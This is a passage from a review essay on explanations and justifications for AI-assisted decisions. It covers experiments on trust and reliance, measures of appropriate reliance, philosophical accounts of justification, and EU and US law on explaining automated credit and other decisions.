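| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| All answers, weighted 75 to 25 | 73% | 74% |

People trusted the AI significantly more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, but they caught significantly fewer of its mistakes. They followed 52% of the wrong advice with the list, compared with 37% when the AI showed pictures of similar meals. They were roughly 1.6 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice with the list, and 2.1 times as likely with the pictures. Overall accuracy barely shows this difference, because three-quarters of the advice was right and people did slightly better on that part with the list.

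The pictures may have made some mistakes easier to see. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could notice the difference.

In this experiment, participants who saw either kind of explanation got 74% of their answers right, compared with 68% for those who saw advice alone, and they also trusted the AI more. However, only 19 participants saw advice alone. A researcher who made only that comparison would have found that trust and performance rose together, and might have chosen the ingredient list because people trusted it most.

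### Proxy tasks

Many researchers test explanations with a *proxy task*, an artificial exercise used in place of the real decision. Participants typically predict the AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues also ran a proxy task, with 183 people, the same photographs and nearly the same explanations. They told participants the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's decision.

The preferences reversed in the proxy task, where people trusted the AI more when it showed them similar meals (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% would have chosen that version for judging real meals. Their accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation, so the proxy task also gave no indication that one kind would help people catch more mistakes.

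Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, and participants found the ingredient lists more demanding, whereas people who only have to judge a meal can glance at the list, find it plausible and accept the advice. The experiments did not test this directly, but a smaller study is consistent with it. In that study, eight of the 11 people who made the real decisions while thinking aloud preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use a system, can change how they use it.

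A loan officer with a pile of applications is probably more like the participants who could ignore the explanations. Results from participants who had to read every explanation carefully may therefore overstate how well such an officer would use the explanations.

### One hundred decisions

Measuring behaviour avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, but some measures of behaviour don't show whether people relied on the right advice. Suppose a person answers 100 two-choice questions, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The person's first answers and the AI's advice are each right 70 times, but not on all the same questions. Whenever the AI agrees with the first answer, the person keeps it.

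| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer matches the AI, without justifications | Final answer matches the AI, with justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 86 |

Agreement with the AI rises from 74 decisions to 86. Appropriate reliance, meaning right advice followed plus wrong advice rejected, does not change:

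without justifications: 50 + 8 + (20 − 6) = 72

with justifications: 50 + 14 + (20 − 12) = 72

The justifications corrected six mistakes and caused six others. They also made agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Without justifications, 58 of the 74 accepted answers were right (78%), compared with 64 of 86 (74%) with them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure reliance on AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer after first disagreeing. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. In the table, for example, switching rises from 14 to 26 of 40 disagreements, but 6 of the 12 extra switches are mistakes.

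Ten of the studies used a more informative measure that looks only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. In the table, relative AI reliance rises from 40% to 70%, while relative self-reliance falls from 70% to 40%. A researcher could present the same justifications as a success or a failure by publishing only one of these figures.

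These measures leave out the 60 cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because such agreement does not show that the advice had any influence. But in ten of those cases both were wrong, and a good justification might have exposed the weakness of their shared answer.

Definitions of overreliance also vary. If it means ending up with the AI's wrong answer, it rises in the table from 16 of 30 cases (53%) to 22 (73%). One formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only right answers that people abandoned, as a share of all disagreements, and by that formula overreliance rises from 15% to 30%. Both calculations are legitimate, but a meta-analysis that pooled them as one quantity would be combining different measures.

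The two relative measures require people to answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies used such a design. Answering first is also a cognitive forcing function, which can reduce overreliance. These experiments may therefore make people look more careful than they would be at work, where the recommendation is often on the screen from the start. The participants were also mostly unlike professionals, since 20 of the studies recruited novices.

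### Trust that matches the system

A better questionnaire could still help, because behaviour alone does not show what a person expects of a system. Most trust scales run from low to high. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) argue that such scales are incomplete, drawing on work in organisational psychology that treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions. Low trust is a lack of confidence that someone will help, while high distrust is active wariness of harm. A doctor who expects a system to be useful but watches for its mistakes can have both high trust and high distrust.

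The distinction matters because lowering trust in general makes people reject good advice along with bad. To avoid overreliance, they need to recognise particular reasons for doubt. On a single scale from distrust to trust, the watchful doctor would get the same middling score as a colleague with no opinion. Visser and colleagues concede that the two-dimensional theory has had little empirical testing, so it supports measuring distrust more strongly than it supports any particular way of measuring it.

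Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, took a different approach and compared people's expectations with what the system could actually do. They tested an image-recognition system that finds parts of the body and identifies actions such as running. Their two main measures are, in simplified form:

justified positive trust = images the person expects the system to get right / images it does get right

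justified negative trust = images the person expects the system to get wrong / images it does get wrong

The first measure is the share of the system's correct answers that a person expected to be correct, and the second is the share of its errors that the person expected. Suppose the system is right about 80 images out of 100. Someone who expects it to succeed every time scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Someone who expects 72 of the 80 correct answers and 12 of the 20 errors scores 90% and 60%. A trust questionnaire would probably rank the first person higher, although the second has a much better idea of when to believe the system.

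The system gave its explanations in a dialogue. A participant saw a blurred photograph, had to decide whether the person in it was walking or running, and asked questions such as where the left arm was. The system responded by sharpening a small circle of the image, chosen using an estimate of what the participant already understood. Akula and colleagues tested 120 people in three groups. The group with the dialogue scored significantly higher on both kinds of justified trust than the group that saw only the system's answers. The third group, which saw the answers with saliency maps, a type of heat map, did no better than the group with answers alone.

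The groups did not differ significantly in how understandable they rated the explanations, so these ratings alone would not have shown the improvement found in the prediction test. However, the test may have favoured the dialogue, since its questions covered the same three ways of detecting body parts that the dialogue was designed to reveal.

Predicting where a system will fail is also a proxy task. Participants who know that the system often misses a left arm don't have to make a decision with that knowledge, face no deadline and lose nothing by checking. The meal experiment gives reason to doubt that people would study the explanations as closely when making their own decisions.

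## Law, case studies and interviews: what people affected by a decision are owed

In most of the experiments so far, participants could accept or reject a system's advice. A refused loan applicant has no such choice, and trusting the lender's model would not change the decision. Several writers therefore defend justification without claiming that it improves reliance. They argue that an institution with power over people owes them reasons why its decisions are acceptable, as a court owes reasons to the losing side.

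### The organ queue

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. Suppose John gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His reason explains what he did but does not justify it, because he could have asked a doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to give something like a machine's motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues think they usually fail. A justification is meant to give only normative reasons, which people can work out without examining the inside of the model.

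In the main example, an algorithm has placed Tom, who needs a kidney, low in the queue. Tom could not learn from feature weights why his place is fair. A justification would be based on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many healthy years it would give him compared with other patients. It might also exclude some considerations, such as race.

Babic and colleagues then imagine an extreme queue. Fifty patients are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health apart from their kidneys, and fifty are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order. They consider the argument that a random draw set it, so the procedure was neutral whatever its result. They reject lotteries for organs in ordinary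 circumstances, but think one might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency.

The lottery defence also depends on a fact about how the queue came about. The number of ways to choose which 50 of the 100 patients come first is

100! / (50! × 50!) ≈ 10²⁹

and only one of them puts all the white patients first. Tom would have every reason to disbelieve the hospital. A justification that appeals to a fair procedure works only if the institution actually followed it, and to show that, the institution has to explain what it did.

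Their influenza example has the same feature. A hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. If the white patients are sicker, the rule may be defensible. If the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, the rule is hard to defend. Someone has to find out which is true before deciding whether the refusals were justified.

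Babic and colleagues support their view that motives don't matter by pointing to appeal courts. An appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not speculate about what moved that judge. Babic and colleagues acknowledge an exception for extreme cases such as a bribe. The exception may be wider than they suggest, since it should also cover a lender that refuses people because of their religion.

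They offer several grounds for a duty to justify decisions. Stating a reason exposes an institution to challenge and can make a society think about its rules. It can also show respect to the person who loses out, even if it gives them no remedy. They recognise that justifications can also be an "opiate for the masses" that suppresses criticism, and say we should reconsider having them if this is the best case for them. The duty would vary with the decision. Nobody needs a justification for each automated share trade, but a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. In cases between these, people could apply for one.

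Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. But they say people rather than machines should generally justify it, because justification requires choosing between competing values. Their argument therefore gives little support to the automatically generated paragraphs in most of the experiments above.

### Why accuracy is not enough

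Other philosophers think explanation is unnecessary if a system is accurate enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies that accurate advice does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than the 55.5% achieved without the AI, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People can also rely on an AI too much. In Dell'Acqua's (2022) study of 181 professional recruiters, those with an 85% accurate AI put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

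These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that feature weights and counterfactuals have done little to improve performance in experiments, and suggests that they fail because they don't give people real understanding. This is possible, but only a handful of studies support the claim that better explanations would improve reliance.

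The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant may accept every fact in the lender's file and still object to the reasoning, for example because both defaults happened during a stay in hospital. The applicant can only make that objection if they know that the defaults mattered. A justification written afterwards also gives the applicant something to dispute, but refuting it may not change the outcome if the decision was based on something else.

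Buijsman adds reasons for explaining decisions even if explanations did not change outcomes. People need to know how institutions decide so they can plan their lives, argue their own case and hold officials to account. Publishing a system's purpose, error rates and biases helps them challenge the system as a whole, but not a particular refusal.

No current method explains large neural networks well enough to meet these demands, so a strict requirement would rule them out of high-stakes work. Buijsman avoids this by requiring an explanation of the *decision*, not of the AI, and gives three examples of how to arrange the work:

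- **Sepsis.** The AI suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then diagnose the patient from the test results, which they can explain without mentioning the AI.
- **Breast screening.** One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, and if either suspects cancer, the patient goes for further tests.
- **Health insurance.** The AI scores each claim, and the company pays the high-scoring ones automatically. An employee examines the rest without AI assistance and can give reasons for any refusal.

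In the insurance example, the employee's reasons can both explain and justify the refusal, so the company can give an account that is both honest and acceptable. However, someone must examine every claim the company might refuse. The separation is also imperfect, because an employee who realises that only low-scoring claims arrive knows roughly how the AI rated them, and a woman whose scan only the AI flagged cannot learn why it was flagged.

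Buijsman agrees with Babic and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest, since both want reasons for the decision rather than a description of how the system works. They disagree about whether those reasons must be the ones somebody used to make the decision. If the aim is to let people correct mistakes, Buijsman has the better case.

### Acceptance and persuasion

Tajouri and colleagues see justification as a search for the recipient's reasoned agreement, a view they base on two thinkers. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a kind of discussion in which people look impartially for the best argument instead of trying to get their way. The legal theorist Chaïm Perelman held that no argument is binding in itself, and that arguing is a gradual search for reasons that a particular audience will accept.

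From these ideas they derive four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or as a justification.

| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system works | The system meets scientific standards |
| Norm-oriented | The norms its designers actually followed | The result complies with a norm, whether or not anyone had it in mind |
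| Expressive | The values behind the designers' choices | Values that the recipient shares |
| Communicative | A discussion that helps the recipient understand | A discussion about whether the decision is legitimate |

They apply the models to university admissions in France. Until 2018, applicants used a national platform called APB, which sometimes drew lots between equally good candidates for oversubscribed courses. France's highest administrative court found in December 2017 that the lotteries had no legal basis, and a new platform, Parcoursup, replaced APB. Parcoursup allocates places with a matching algorithm, but each university decides how to assess its applicants, whether by hand or with its own algorithm.

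Applicants file around 23,000 formal appeals a year. Some departments also receive 500 to 1,000 direct requests, which they answer with standard letters. Tajouri and colleagues rely mainly on *Contester Parcoursup* (2024), a book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie that quotes staff and parents, and conducted no new interviews. They find that all four kinds of justification failed.

| Model | What the institutions offered | What rejected applicants wanted |
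|---|---|---|
| Technical | Help with how the platform works | Advice on where to apply |
| Norm-oriented | Assurance that the system is legal | Places for students who had earned them |
| Expressive | An efficient match of students to places | Recognition as individuals |
| Communicative | Standard replies | A conversation with the people running the course |

The technical answer was unlikely to satisfy anyone, because the matching algorithm works from the universities' own assessments. An applicant who wants to know why a law faculty preferred other people will not find out from an explanation of the algorithm.

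On the separate platform for master's degrees, the stated reason could also be false. According to the book, regulations prohibit selection by grades, but the director of one law programme said that staff did so anyway. The platform told rejected applicants that their level was "satisfactory", while those admitted had been rated "excellent". One rejected applicant, who wanted to become a notary and had completed internships in the profession, felt that nobody had considered her plans. She could have argued at length about her motivation without addressing the real reason.

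The case is good evidence of what went wrong for people who complained, but weaker evidence about applicants in general. In a 2023 poll, 83% of respondents called the experience stressful, but only 27% of students in a 2019 survey called the platform unfair. Tajouri and colleagues recommend real dialogue between applicants and universities, but they have no comparison showing that it would work better, and they doubt that French universities have the staff for it.

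Judging a justification by whether its recipient accepts it risks letting an institution say whatever works. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that a justification can be "strategic", meaning that the institution gives reasons the recipient will find acceptable instead of the true ones. They also allow an institution to cite a norm that played no part in designing the system, and say this can make a justification more powerful. As a safeguard, they require acceptance to come from reasoned deliberation, in which the recipient can answer back and the institution may have to change its mind.

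This excludes the crudest manipulation, but the quality of deliberation depends on the facts available to both sides. The students who argued with a language model in Jones and colleagues' experiments could reply to it, and it still persuaded them of falsehoods about as often as of truths. That model was instructed to win, which Habermas's ideal forbids, but an applicant cannot know whether a university's representative is sincere. A more demanding test would be whether the recipient would still accept the reason after learning how the decision was really made. The would-be notary would probably not have accepted the reason she was given. To apply this test, the institution would also have to explain how it made the decision.

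### What a justification for decision subjects could look like

Kolářová and Schmude also want both, and make three claims for adding justifications to explanations.

They argue that justifications meet people's need to know what the institution behind a system is trying to achieve. They also expect justifications to help people decide whether to accept a decision or contest it, and through which channel. Designers who know they will have to defend their goals in public may also consider those goals more carefully from the start. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) supports this last claim from an engineering perspective. A feature has a large weight because it improved predictions during training, so any defence of that weight leads back to choices people made about data and goals.

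Kolářová and Schmude propose that justifications should be:

- *normative*, describing the values and intentions behind the system;
- *argumentative*, presenting several points of view;
- *challengeable*, inviting disagreement instead of claiming authority;
- *relational*, suited to the relationship between the institution and the recipient.

Kolářová and Schmude illustrate these principles with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. Its deployment stopped in 2020. One design gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification can harm the people the system rates. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution said guided the system's development. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the system lives up to these principles in practice.

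Unusually, the first design gives readers a case against the system as well as for it. The second design needs the sheet because an institution can list admirable principles regardless of what its system does. Both designs concern the system as a whole, so a jobseeker who reads them still cannot tell whether their own rating is right.

Kolářová and Schmude warn that without explanations as evidence, an institution can tune its justifications to satisfy readers while hiding discrimination. They want oversight bodies to do most of the checking, with a simple way for individuals to trigger a review. Cookie banners illustrate the risk of relying on individuals, since they gave internet users formal control over their data, but many people click them away.

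### What people and professionals ask for

The evidence that people affected by decisions want justifications is weaker than these arguments suggest. Kolářová and Schmude note that earlier studies of what people want to know about AI systems did not separate facts about a system from the values behind it. According to Tajouri and colleagues, rejected French applicants usually asked for both. The physicians in the MYCIN survey ranked explanation first, but a doctor who wants a program to "explain" its advice may want to know the steps the program took, the medical grounds for the advice, or both.

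The most encouraging result comes from a system for distributing donated food, which Lee and colleagues (2019, described by Kolářová and Schmude) designed with the community it served. Participants helped set the system's values by choosing how much weight to give to matters such as income and travel time, and they became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. Because they had a say as well as a justification, the result does not show that reading about somebody else's values would have had the same effect.

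In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of computer-generated explanation for a credit decision, including SHAP values, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method complied with EU data protection law, and they judged each one largely by whether it would help a person exercise their rights. The group was small and hand-picked, and lawyers may value grounds for a challenge more than most applicants do.

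### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22 gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic involved. An explicit right to an explanation of the individual decision appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and lawyers have argued for years about its legal force.

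The EU Court of Justice settled part of the argument in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

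The ruling requires an explanation in the strict sense, so a letter describing sensible lending principles that the company did not apply would not satisfy it. Official guidance on the GDPR, which State and colleagues quote, mixes explanation with justification. Under this guidance, a lender that relies on a credit score should be able to explain the score and its rationale. The lender should also tell the applicant that scoring supports "fair and responsible lending decisions" and that it tests its scoring methods regularly. A lender could put those last two statements in every refusal letter, whether or not the refusal was right.

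Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people base on the output of certain high-risk systems, so it applies to cases that Article 22 does not cover. It gives those seriously affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the new dates do not by themselves determine when people can use the right.

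Górski points out that Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right, and concludes that people refused loans must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. Article 18(8) of the directive entitles them to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Górski argues that "explanation" here should include a legal justification, because a purely technical one would let lenders comply only formally.

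This is a proposed reading of the law, and the wording does not clearly support it. Tajouri and colleagues observe that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act explicitly requires a justification. But the directive sets a standard for judging one. Lenders must base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. If a borrower found out that they were refused because of their postcode, they could argue that the lender broke this rule.

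American law is more explicit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons, either automatically or on request. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

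An American notice can therefore be completely faithful without justifying the decision. It is still more useful to the applicant than a persuasive letter that omits the real reason, because an applicant who sees that the decision depended on an odd factor, such as the age of a car, can challenge it.

To win that challenge, the applicant needs evidence of a mistake, such as a default that belongs to somebody else, as well as reasons for the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and argues that research on accountability has confused them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly distinguishes contesting a decision from getting advice on how to reverse it. Someone who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan changes their own situation, while someone who contests a refusal maintains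 that they would have repaid the loan anyway. Huang and Grote add that knowing how uncertain the model was can help, although this is neither an explanation nor a justification. An applicant has a good argument for a second look if their score fell just short of the threshold and the model often errs by more than that gap.
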